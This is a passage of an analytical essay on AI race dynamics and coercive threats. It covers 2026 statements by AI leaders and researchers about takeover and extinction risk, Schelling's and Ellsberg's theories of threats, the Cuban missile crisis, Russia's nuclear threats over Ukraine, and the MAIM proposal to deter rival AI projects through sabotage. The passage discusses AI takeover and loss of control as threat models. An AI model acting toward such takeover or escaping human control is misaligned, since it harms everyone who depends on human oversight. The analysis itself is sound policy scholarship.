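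The lab also has to stay safer than its rival while it hurries. If racing raises the lab's own risk from 20 to 30 percent, its safety advantage disappears, and if the rival speeds up in response, racing has made things worse. A lab's belief that it is safer justifies racing only if the safety gap is real, the rival won't hold back, getting ahead would stop the rival, and hurrying doesn't eliminate the gap. All four conditions could hold at once, but a lab that has checked only the first has no good case for racing.

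### What AI leaders and staff said in 2026

Holod's *Топ-менеджеры ИИ-компаний увольняются из-за страха уничтожить человечество* (2025), citing Axios, reports that Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent and Musk put it at 20 percent. In September 2026 the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, about a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, he considered the figure not unreasonable but said nobody knows how to estimate it reliably.

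Paul Christiano, a board member of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, said in a 2026 lecture that developing AI as fast as possible would carry something like a 50% chance of an AI takeover. He hopes the real risk is much lower, because he doesn't expect the world to develop it that fast. He also warned that no such estimate is based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable events. An estimate of takeover risk also shouldn't be read as the risk of human extinction, since a takeover might leave many people alive.

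On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but that "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (Outlook Business, *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*), which is an example of the saviour premium.

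Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only four months of that at Anthropic, and he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. He still had equity in OpenAI (Axios, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He worried that pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. So his resignation is good evidence of what he believed, but it doesn't reveal any particular safety failure.

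Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports both statements. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

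Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree that the danger is large, yet one quit and the other stayed. An estimate of the total danger can't settle that choice, because the rival matters as much as the danger does. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction with or without them may reasonably stay and try to lower it, while someone who thinks their work is speeding up the race may reasonably leave.

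### What the companies did

The companies' conduct was mixed. In March, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company refused the department on safety grounds. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anyone at Anthropic who believed that restraint just hands the work to a competitor would have seen this as confirmation.

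In August, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just said its own most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed its stated safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, about two weeks after that report. Inc. Russia reports that on November 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and had delayed Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its own safety standards.

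A company with a close rival can therefore respond to danger without waiting for an agreement. But these delays were short, and a cyberattack by OpenAI's model would harm OpenAI more than its competitors, by damaging its reputation and exposing it to lawsuits. So the delays are weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger that fell equally on its competitors.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that more than two dozen sources had warned that AI was becoming powerful faster than people could learn to control it. Some staff wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought they could fix the problem, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted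 safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when ..."

The sources had seen models that outsiders can't examine, which makes their testimony valuable but very hard to check. Two dozen people are enough to show that the worry exists inside both companies, but too few to show how common it is among their thousands of colleagues.

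### The case for carrying on

On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk agreed, President Trump rejected the idea, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins." He blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't materialize, though he accepted that AI needed some regulation. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, an Associated Press story carried by WSVN, also quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who wanted some safety measures but said that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. The next day, Trump called attempts to limit AI part of a "sick conspiracy" and said that he was the only guardrail it needed, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026).

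The argument that the danger is small is separate from the argument that losing would be worse, and it has support outside the White House. Critics told Axios that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from new competitors. Jensen Huang, who also has an interest in the outcome because his company, Nvidia, sells chips to the labs, called the fears a distraction. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that he also said the labs should be shut down if their models proved unsafe, and that they would face enormous liability for any damage.

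The suspicion of hype fits some of the evidence, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. Hype explains Coxon's case less well, because he gave up shares by leaving, and it doesn't explain why staff would privately tell reporters that their employers should stop training models. But even sincere experts can be wrong. The published estimates are personal judgments, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety.

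Someone who takes the danger seriously can still rationally race to avoid losing. Suppose an American official counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and Chinese dominance as a loss of 10, and thinks that holding back would avoid a 1 percent chance of catastrophe but make Chinese dominance 20 percentage points more likely. Holding back would then reduce the expected loss from catastrophe by 1 and raise the expected loss from Chinese dominance by 2, so the official would race. If holding back avoided a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the reduction would be 10 and the official would hold back. Trump's supporters and Hubinger could therefore value the outcomes identically and disagree only about the odds. If China would build an equally dangerous system anyway, racing could look better even to someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate.

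David Sacks, who shaped the administration's light-touch approach to AI, told the companies to slow down and stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, according to Reporter.gr's *Κόντρα στο ρεύμα ο Τραμπ*. This is a reasonable challenge to a company that is well ahead, because its restraint alone could lower the danger. It is less fair to a company with a rival just behind, which could lose its lead without making anyone much safer.

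Trump also argued that winning would help the United States deal with the risks of AI. This is the saviour premium claimed for a country instead of a lab, and it needs the same support. American developers would have to be safer than Chinese ones even while racing, and their success would have to keep China from building a dangerous system of its own. Trump gave no details of the rules that would make American AI safer.

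## How does a shared risk become a threat, and has it worked?

A government that uses a shared danger to get its way, as Kennedy did over Cuba, succeeds only if its opponent takes the threat seriously. A threat to start a war that would destroy both countries is hard to take seriously, because a government that carried it out after its opponent refused would lose its own cities and gain nothing.

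Some threats don't have this problem. Schelling points out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had first calculated whether this was good policy. Countries usually defend themselves without much calculation. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a policy choice, and an opponent can always hope that a government will choose differently.

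Nuclear weapons make the problem worse. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, considers two states that can each devastate the other even after a surprise attack, so each can make the other lose more in any conflict than it could gain. Powell asks why these abilities don't cancel out, leaving neither state able to coerce the other.

### How likely does punishment have to be?

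In December 1958, a woman handed a note to a bank teller in New York. She wrote that she had a glass of acid and two men with her, and that somebody would get shot if the teller refused to pay. He gave her $3,420. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells the case from the first of six public lectures Ellsberg gave in Boston the following March.

The teller didn't need to be sure that the glass held acid. Suppose that resisting costs him nothing if the woman is bluffing, complying costs him 20, and an attack costs him 100. If there is a one-in-five chance of an attack, resisting also costs him 20 on average. Ellsberg called this the *critical risk*, the chance of punishment above which the target of a threat prefers to comply. If $K$ is the cost of complying and $M$ the cost of punishment, it is

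$$p_c = \frac{K}{M}.$$

If the target would lose 10 by complying and 1,000 by being punished, the critical risk is 1 percent. The target should then comply even if it is 98 percent sure that the threatener is bluffing.

A threatener can also improve its chances by asking for less, since halving the demand halves the critical risk. Fear of further demands raises it. If the target expects nine more demands of the same size, giving in means losing 100 instead of 10, and the critical risk rises to 10 percent. This is one reason why a blackmailer's promise not to ask again matters as much as its threats.

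But the costs are the target's estimates, so the threatener has to guess them. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail was an art and not a matter of logic.

### Four ways to be believed

Ellsberg listed four main ways to make a costly threat plausible.

A threatener can bind itself by removing its own option of backing down. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) gives the example of American troops in Europe. The troops served as a "trip wire" because a Soviet attack would involve the United States whether or not it wanted to fight.

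A threatener can also put up a forfeit, something it will lose by backing down, such as its reputation. In his televised speech on October 22, 1962, Kennedy said that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union." Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reproduces a passage in which Schelling calls this a declaration of "automaticity." But Kennedy could still have broken his word, so the speech was closer to a forfeit than to an irrevocable commitment.

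**Making the victim unsure of what would be rational.** The teller didn't know how much the woman feared prison or how badly she needed the money. A target that doesn't know how much the threatener stands to lose can't safely assume that carrying out the threat would be irrational.

A leader can make a threat believable by seeming irrational, or by being irrational. Ellsberg's example was Hitler. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin*, he argued that the decision to abandon Czechoslovakia at Munich hinged on Hitler's determination to carry out his threats of war. Schelling doubted that seeming irrational would work for long for a government that also has to appear responsible. It also weakens the assurance that giving in will make the target safer, because the leader might still attack for no good reason.

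### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. Pauly and McDermott retell his analogy of two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because the fall would kill both. But either can step closer to the edge, where the ground is loose, and the other may give in before somebody slips.

Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance." The threatener says that war may follow if the target refuses, and that it can't be sure of preventing one. Since the threatener doesn't have to deliberately start a war, the target can believe the threat without believing that the threatener is suicidal.

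To create a shared risk, a government has to do something that makes events harder to control, such as putting forces on alert, stopping ships or fighting a limited war. It can't just announce that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. Schelling therefore came to see the forces in Europe more as a series of trip wires than as a single one. Each had some chance of setting off a general war, and the danger grew as an attacker advanced.

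A limited risk also gives the threatener some protection if it has misjudged its opponent. If it threatens certain war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, it must fight or show that it was bluffing. With a threat of a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can carry out the threat and still have nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war.

### High enough to work, low enough to bear

A promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails. If nothing could go wrong, a threatener would have no reason to limit the size of its threat, because it would never have to carry the threat out. But in practice, the target may misunderstand the threat, lose control of its own forces, or care less about disaster than the threatener supposes.

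Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the target yields and loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. Let $x$ be the chance that defiance leads to catastrophe, and $P$ the chance that the target will defy the threat however large $x$ is. With a critical risk of 1 percent, any $x$ below that persuades nobody. Above it, the threat is worth on average

$$10(1-P) - 1{,}000Px,$$

which is positive only if

$$x < \frac{1-P}{100P}.$$

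At $P = 25$ percent, the ceiling is 3 percent, so the workable range runs from 1 to 3 percent. The threatener should stay just above the floor, since in this model a larger risk persuades no additional opponents and increases the expected loss when the threat fails. A threat of certain catastrophe would work just as often, but its average payoff would be −242.5.

| Chance that the target won't yield | Lowest risk that works | Highest risk worth running | Value of the threat at a 1% risk |
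|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1% | 9% | 8 |
| **25%** | 1% | 3% | 5 |
| **40%** | 1% | 1.5% | 2 |
| **50%** | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| **60%** | 1% | 0.67% | −2 |

With these payoffs, no threat is worth making once the target is at least as likely to resist as to yield. If the chance of resistance, $P$, is 60 percent, the largest risk the threatener would accept is too small to sway even the targets that would yield to a larger one. A threatener who thinks $P$ is 25 percent when it is really 60 will still make the threat, and the calculation won't reveal the mistake.

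Schelling notes that a fixed $P$ is a somewhat special assumption. It fits a world where burglars either steal for money and will respond to a sufficient threat, or steal for fun and won't respond at all. If targets vary more gradually, a larger risk persuades more of them, so it may be worth setting the risk above the floor.

The danger may also arrive before the target can comply. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who accelerates and says he will crash unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver has to start risking a crash before the hitchhiker will believe him. Suppose both sides face half the threatened risk before a willing target can comply. The ceiling would then be about 2 percent, even if every target were willing. If they had to face the whole risk first, the ceiling would fall just below 1 percent and the range would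 disappear. A threat that takes effect quickly is therefore dangerous to the threatener if the target needs days to consult its government and recall its ships.

### Machines that retaliate automatically

A threatener could go to the other extreme and make retaliation certain. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, imagined a "doomsday machine," a computer connected to enough bombs to destroy all human life. The computer would detonate the bombs if the Soviet Union took a specified action, such as exploding five nuclear weapons over the United States. Nobody could bribe, frighten or persuade the machine to hold back, so the threat would be completely credible.

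Kahn didn't recommend building one. He thought a deterrent should be controllable as well as frightening, and a single mistake by the machine or its designers would kill everybody. The machine fixes $x$ at 100 percent if the target defies the threat and adds some chance of catastrophe even if the target obeys, so it would be a very bad way to demand a small concession.

Automatic retaliation makes more sense for deterring a nuclear attack, because a country that has already lost its cities has much less to lose by retaliating. The country's main difficulty may be that nobody is left alive to give the order. Pauly and McDermott say that the Russians came closest to building an automatic system, citing the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

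Hoffman describes Perimeter, an only partly automatic system that Soviet forces put into service in 1985. Soviet leaders had to activate it during a crisis, and it then checked for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. If it found both, a few officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

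The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have frightened the United States. It may have done more to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to fire at the first warning, which may be false. If so, Perimeter made a mistaken war somewhat less likely, although it was also one more system that could fail.

### A contest of resolve

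In a crisis, each side can create risk for the other. Powell describes brinkmanship between nuclear states as a contest in which both states keep raising the risk until one finds it intolerable or events get out of control. He defines a state's *resolve* as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail.

Resolve is the risk of nuclear war at which standing firm and backing down have equal expected value, $R = (G+D)/(G+L)$, where $G$ is the gain from prevailing, $D$ the loss from backing down and $L$ the loss in a nuclear war.

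Suppose two states would each gain 10 by prevailing and lose 1,000 in a war. The first would lose 10 by backing down, so its resolve, the highest risk of war it would accept rather than back down, is about 2 percent. The second would lose 30, perhaps because the disputed territory is next door, so its resolve is about 4 percent. The second state has an advantage, even though their weapons are equally destructive, because it would lose more by backing down.

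If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis. The less resolute state can see that its opponent will accept more risk, so it does better to give way before any danger builds up. It doesn't need to know exactly how resolute each state is. A brinkmanship crisis occurs only when the balance of resolve is unclear and each side thinks the other will probably back down.

In brinkmanship theory, Powell argues, leaders are reluctant to run risks. They raise the risk a little at a time because they find backing down even worse. Critics who take this reluctance as evidence against the theory share a common misunderstanding, that brinkmanship is a strategy of maximizing risk, which is how Richard Betts describes it in his study of nuclear crises.

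Defenses can have an awkward effect on this contest. If missile defense halved the first state's expected loss in a war, its resolve would rise from about 2 to about 4 percent, and it would press its demands harder. Powell concludes that unless American defenses were extremely effective, they would probably raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. (In later work, he adds that states can also trade military power against risk.)

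### Thirteen days in October

The Cuban missile crisis is the usual example of successful brinkmanship. Kennedy learned of the Soviet missile sites on October 16, 1962. His advisers at first discussed only air strikes and an invasion, but in a straw poll on October 20 they favored a blockade by 11 to 6. Powell quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg's conclusion that leading American officials thought war could come without a deliberate decision, accepted some risk of it, and consciously manipulated that risk.

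In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019) explain why a blockade suited this purpose. It was unlikely to start a nuclear war immediately, but once Kennedy began it, he couldn't fully control what ships' captains, pilots and generals would do.

In one model, the crisis is a game of chicken that lasts up to 13 days. Each day, both leaders decide whether to concede. If neither does, war breaks out with a probability that rises daily. A leader gains 1 by winning, loses 1 by conceding alone, and loses between 0 and 10 in a war. Neither knows how much the other would lose in a war. Leaders who dread war most concede early, so if neither has conceded after a week, each is probably facing a tough opponent.

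| Date | Event | Chance of war if neither concedes | Chance that each side concedes | Overall chance of war that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oct. 16** | Kennedy sees the photographs | 1% | 1.5% | 1% |
| **Oct. 22** | Kennedy announces the blockade | 10% | 14% | 7% |
| **Oct. 24** | The blockade begins | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| **Oct. 26** | Attitudes harden in Washington | 50% | 23% | 30% |
| **Oct. 27** | A missile brings down an American U-2 spy plane | 75% | 21% | 46% |
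| **Oct. 28** | Khrushchev announces the withdrawal | 100% | 16% | 71% |

The figures in the last column apply only if the crisis has lasted until that day. They are lower than those in the third column because one side may concede in time. The figure of 100 percent for October 28 is based on the assumption that the United States would have gone ahead with its invasion plans if Khrushchev had held out.

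Dixit and colleagues put the cumulative probability of disaster at nearly 60 percent, but their daily figures imply a total of about 16 percent when each day's risk is weighted by the chance that the crisis was still going on. In the model, there is only a 19 percent chance that neither leader would have conceded by the end of October 22, so most such crises would end before the worst days. The weighting doesn't change the 46 percent risk for October 27, which was probably more relevant to anyone in Washington that evening.

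Dixit and colleagues emphasize that the inputs are guesses. They based the middle of the sequence on estimates attributed to Kennedy, who reportedly put the chance of war at 20 percent when the blockade began and later at "between one out of three and even." They also make the less obvious assumption that no leader regards nuclear war as more than ten times as bad as backing down. Changing that limit to anything from 5 to 20 made little difference. But with a limit of about 100, the same equations give a total risk of only about 2 percent, because nearly every leader concedes in the first few days.

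So real leaders who thought war was a hundred times worse probably would not have held out until October 27 if they had understood the danger. Dixit and colleagues suggest that both leaders were unusually hard-line or that they underestimated the risk for much of the crisis. In a 2023 revision of the same paper, *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath still describe the risks as "frighteningly high."

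Some analysts seem to have underestimated the risk of war during the Cuban missile crisis. Ellsberg, then a junior analyst working on the crisis, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. They reasoned that Khrushchev had to back down because the United States had far more nuclear weapons. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates were right, because he had not known how much control the leaders were losing. Kennedy's estimates suggest that he knew the danger was large, but even he didn't know about some of the worst incidents.

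### What the leaders didn't control

On the American side, the Navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures despite Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's instructions to be gentler. A U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Without Kennedy's authorization, General Curtis LeMay ordered nuclear bombers to fly past their usual turnaround points toward the Soviet Union, where Soviet radar would detect them.

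Moscow had similar trouble. On October 27, a Soviet commander in Cuba interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow had intended, and his men shot down a U-2. Fidel Castro ordered Cuban gunners to fire on American planes and refused the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order. That same day, the crew of a Soviet submarine near the blockade line considered firing a nuclear torpedo, which the US Navy didn't know they had. According to crew member Vadim Orlov, three officers had to agree to fire it, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused.

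These incidents made the threat credible, but they also show how poorly leaders can control the amount of risk. Dixit and colleagues describe brinkmanship as a "deliberate and controlled loss of control." A threatener following the calculation above would want to keep the risk between, say, 1 and 3 percent. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could have controlled it that precisely, and by the last weekend both were trying to reduce a danger that their subordinates kept increasing.

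Khrushchev also had to believe that giving in would end the danger. That depended on Kennedy's ability to restrain generals like LeMay, who still wanted to attack after the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw its missiles. If Khrushchev had thought the generals would attack anyway, the blockade would have given him no reason to comply.

Concessions, as well as the threat, helped end the crisis. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which his government already considered obsolete. The Soviet leadership had decided on October 22 not to let the crisis lead to war. By October 25 it was willing to withdraw in return for the promise on Cuba, but it wanted to see whether it could get a better deal. So the Soviets may have gained only the removal of the missiles in Turkey from some of the most dangerous days of the crisis. The Americans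 didn't know that the Soviets were willing to withdraw, and thought war might be a day or two away.

### Does the danger come from accidents or from people?

After the submarine crew's argument and the loss of the U-2, somebody still had to decide whether to start a nuclear war. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott think Schelling's theory neglects this. Unless a country has built a doomsday machine, an accident leads to nuclear war only if someone chooses to respond with nuclear weapons.

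If leaders are rational and always remain in control, the threat seems to disappear, because each can respond to an accident without starting an all-out war that they know would be suicidal. Powell made a version of this argument in the 1980s and concluded that a threat that leaves something to chance depends on somebody acting irrationally.

Pauly and McDermott answer that people do act irrationally, especially under stress or when they face a loss, and that their opponents know it. They describe three sources of risk:

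- **Accidents.** A leader may overreact to a chance event, such as a false warning.
- **Self-control.** A leader may become so angry, frightened or humiliated that he does something he never planned.
- **Control of others.** A subordinate may act without permission, and the opposing leader may mistake this for a deliberate attack.

This account fits October 27 fairly well. Khrushchev hadn't ordered the attack on the U-2, but Kennedy still had to decide how to respond, and he chose not to retaliate. Another president, or Kennedy himself in a different state of mind, might have bombed the missile site. For Moscow, the uncertainty about what Kennedy would do was as real a danger as a technical failure such as a faulty radar.

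*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), in which several scholars discuss the argument, gives an older example. Strategists often cite the outbreak of the First World War as proof that leaders can lose control of events. Trachtenberg argued that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not lose control in 1914 but gave up trying to keep the peace after weeks of stressful negotiation. Historians still dispute this interpretation, but if it is right, the war was not entirely accidental, because it resulted partly from an exhausted chancellor's decision.

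If the psychological account is right, nuclear threats are easier to believe but harder to use. A government can order a ship forward or back, but it can't set an opponent's anger to a chosen level, and it may not recognize its own. The theory is also hard to test. Fear might make one leader give in and another attack, so almost any outcome can seem to fit the theory unless researchers predict how a particular leader will react.

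In the same discussion, the political scientist Joshua Rovner raises a different doubt, that threats of this kind may produce neither leverage nor escalation because opponents mostly ignore them. Pauly and McDermott accept many of his reasons but think the overall effect is still unclear.

### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

Early strategists worried that a leader with Hitler's daring might one day have nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks notes that these fears didn't come true in the Cold War, because both superpowers were cautious. It also warns that with nine countries now holding nuclear weapons, there are more opportunities for blackmail and less reason to expect everybody to be as careful.

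Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behavior. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for states without them. After accounting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons make such threats more likely to succeed.

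They offer two explanations. Nuclear weapons are a poor way to seize territory, so they don't help a state take what it is demanding. Using them would also do a state's own interests serious harm, even if its opponent couldn't retaliate, because other countries might turn against the state that used them. Threats of conventional attack, or of the sabotage that states might threaten against a rival's AI project, are easier to believe because carrying them out would harm the attacker less.

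Matthew Kroenig reached a more favorable conclusion in the same year. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals 54 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for the other side. He argues this is because a state with more weapons would suffer less in a war, for example because it could destroy more of the enemy's missiles first. In the formula for resolve, this means a smaller $L$ and a larger $R$.

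Both studies could be right if nuclear weapons are good for deterrence and poor for compellence. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted demands for change and compared countries that had nuclear weapons with countries that didn't. Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another, and in his study a state could win by defending what it already had.

Kroenig's evidence is thinner, though. His 52 observations are 26 pairs of opponents, each counted once from either side, and the United States appears in many of them. It had the larger arsenal for much of the period, but it was also richer and stronger in other ways. The outcomes are also hard to classify. He treats Cuba as an American victory, which is reasonable since the Soviet Union removed its missiles, but a count of wins leaves out the American promises not to invade Cuba and to withdraw missiles from Turkey.

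Both studies also have a selection problem, which Powell's theory helps explain. When the balance of resolve is obvious, the less resolved state gives way before a crisis begins, and nobody records a successful threat. The data include only cases in which each side had some hope that the other would yield. A low success rate could therefore mean either that nuclear threats don't work or that they work best when the other state yields before any threat is made. Still, the statistics cast doubt on the idea that a nuclear state can simply demand concessions and expect to get them.

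### Russia's threats over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a more recent test. When Russia invaded in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences unlike any in their history, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. That September he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions and promised to defend Russian territory by all available means, adding that this was not a bluff.

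Russia's nuclear threats probably had some deterrent effect. NATO countries did not send troops to fight Russia or try to close Ukraine's airspace, and President Joe Biden said publicly that direct fighting between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war. But even before the invasion, Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, so the threats don't fully explain NATO's restraint. NATO also had its own deterrent, and Russia generally avoided attacking NATO territory while the alliance supplied Ukraine.

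The threats were much less effective as compellence. Ukraine kept fighting, and in November 2022 it recaptured the city of Kherson, in a region that Putin had just declared Russian. Russia withdrew without using a nuclear weapon. According to Bob Woodward's *War* (2024), US intelligence had put the chance of nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russian forces around Kherson faced collapse.

The United States warned that using a tactical nuclear weapon would bring a severe conventional response, rather than making a nuclear threat of its own, as Janice Gross Stein explains in her contribution to Hymans and colleagues. This was easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war, and it gave both sides a point at which to stop escalating if Russia used such a weapon. Pauly and McDermott suggest that such restraint may have produced stable expectations on both sides, an outcome one wouldn't expect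 from Schelling's advice about manipulating risk. They also allow that Russia may have been bad at leaving things to chance, or that everyone was lucky.

Western governments gave Ukraine more powerful weapons in stages: rocket artillery in 2022, tanks in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024. In November 2024 the United States allowed Ukraine to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia. Russia responded by loosening its stated conditions for nuclear use and firing a new type of ballistic missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro, but Western governments continued to supply weapons.

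Schelling called this kind of step-by-step defiance "salami tactics." A nuclear attack would have been out of all proportion to any one shipment, so each step carried less risk than a sudden decision to send everything. But this caution meant that Ukraine often waited months for weapons it eventually received, and to that extent the Russian threats worked.

Each threat that Russia didn't carry out probably made the next one less frightening. Putin's warnings were mostly about what he would choose to do, and opponents learn something about a leader who repeatedly chooses not to act. If a threat instead leaves war to chance, Schelling's reasoning implies that getting through one crisis safely is little evidence about the next, just as surviving one turn at Russian roulette doesn't make the gun safe.

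## Can threats stop a rival from gambling with AI?

Russia's nuclear threats may have helped keep NATO troops out of Ukraine, but they didn't make Ukraine stop fighting. The leading AI projects are already under way, so a government that wanted to halt one in another country would face the harder task of making that country stop something it has already started.

It would have two reasons to try. If the project fails and its developers lose control of their AI, the disaster may reach every country. If the project succeeds, the government behind it may gain a decisive advantage and use it against everyone else. Let $p$ be the chance of loss of control and $L$ the rival's loss if that happens. Let $s$ be the chance that a successful developer goes on to subjugate the rival, and $D$ the rival's loss in that case. The rival can then expect to lose

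$$pL + (1-p)sD.$$

If $p$ is 10 percent, $L$ is 100, $s$ is 50 percent and $D$ is 40, the rival's expected loss is 28. If the developers ruled out loss of control altogether, the expected loss would still be 20, so a promise that the AI will be safe addresses only part of the rival's fear.

The rest is harder to deal with, because a country with a decisive advantage no longer has to keep its promises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible when a country can't credibly commit not to use its AI for domination. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), suggests that the United States could instruct its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit.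 China would also need a way to check that the AI had these instructions and would follow them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM, which relies on threats of sabotage instead of promises. Its name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which a superpower that attacked the other could expect to be destroyed too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A rival could start by covertly interfering with an AI's training and, if that failed, go as far as openly attacking data centers.

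For this to work as deterrence, the rival has to be able to see what the project is doing, and both sides need a rough idea of what would trigger a response. The response has to do enough damage to matter but be limited enough that a government would order it.

Some ways of meeting these conditions look strange. Delaney notes that people who favor MAIM might want a country to build its data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They might also want it to stop short of the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch its projects and interfere without using missiles. (Weaker security would presumably help thieves as well.)

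It is also worth asking how likely sabotage would have to be. Suppose a superintelligence project costs $c$, is worth $V$ if it succeeds, and has a chance $q$ of falling to sabotage. Let $P$ be any further loss that the developer would suffer as a result, for example in a war. The threat deters the project only if

$$q > \frac{V-c}{V+P}.$$

If sabotage does no further harm, the chance of sabotage has to exceed 90 percent to deter a rival whose project would be worth ten times its cost. If the project would be worth a hundred times its cost, the chance has to exceed 99 percent. With a project value of $V = 100$, a cost of $c = 10$ and a further loss of 900 from sabotage, the chance only has to exceed 9 percent.

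A strictly limited response deters a rival from pursuing a large prize only if the response is almost certain to succeed. To deter, a less reliable response must also carry some risk of war, as in brinkmanship, and that risk makes a government reluctant to order it. Most objections to MAIM concern either the reliability of the response or the risk of war.

### Drawing the line

AI progress is gradual, unlike a nuclear attack, which is a distinct event. The most obvious red line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the work of building their successors, but even that would probably begin gradually. Delaney points out that a country could add computing power in small steps and never give its rival a clear moment to act. Western governments used this tactic, known as salami-slicing, when they armed Ukraine. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an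 essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Delaney also gives two replies. The first is that Russia is more careful with its aircraft than it would be if NATO countries never fired, even though it doesn't know exactly what would make them shoot one down. The second is that a state that starts with minor sabotage shows its rival where the line is, which leaves time to negotiate before anything worse happens. Drawing a precise line also has a drawback. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), observes that an opponent who knows where a line is can safely go right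 up to it.

The comparison with aircraft makes MAIM seem somewhat more workable than it is. Both sides can see where an aircraft is, and they can tell whether it has crossed a border without forecasting its future abilities. Sabotage also works as a signal only if the target knows who did it and why. A covert attack that looks like a malfunction may slow a project down, but it doesn't warn anyone about the next step.

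### Hidden and hardened projects

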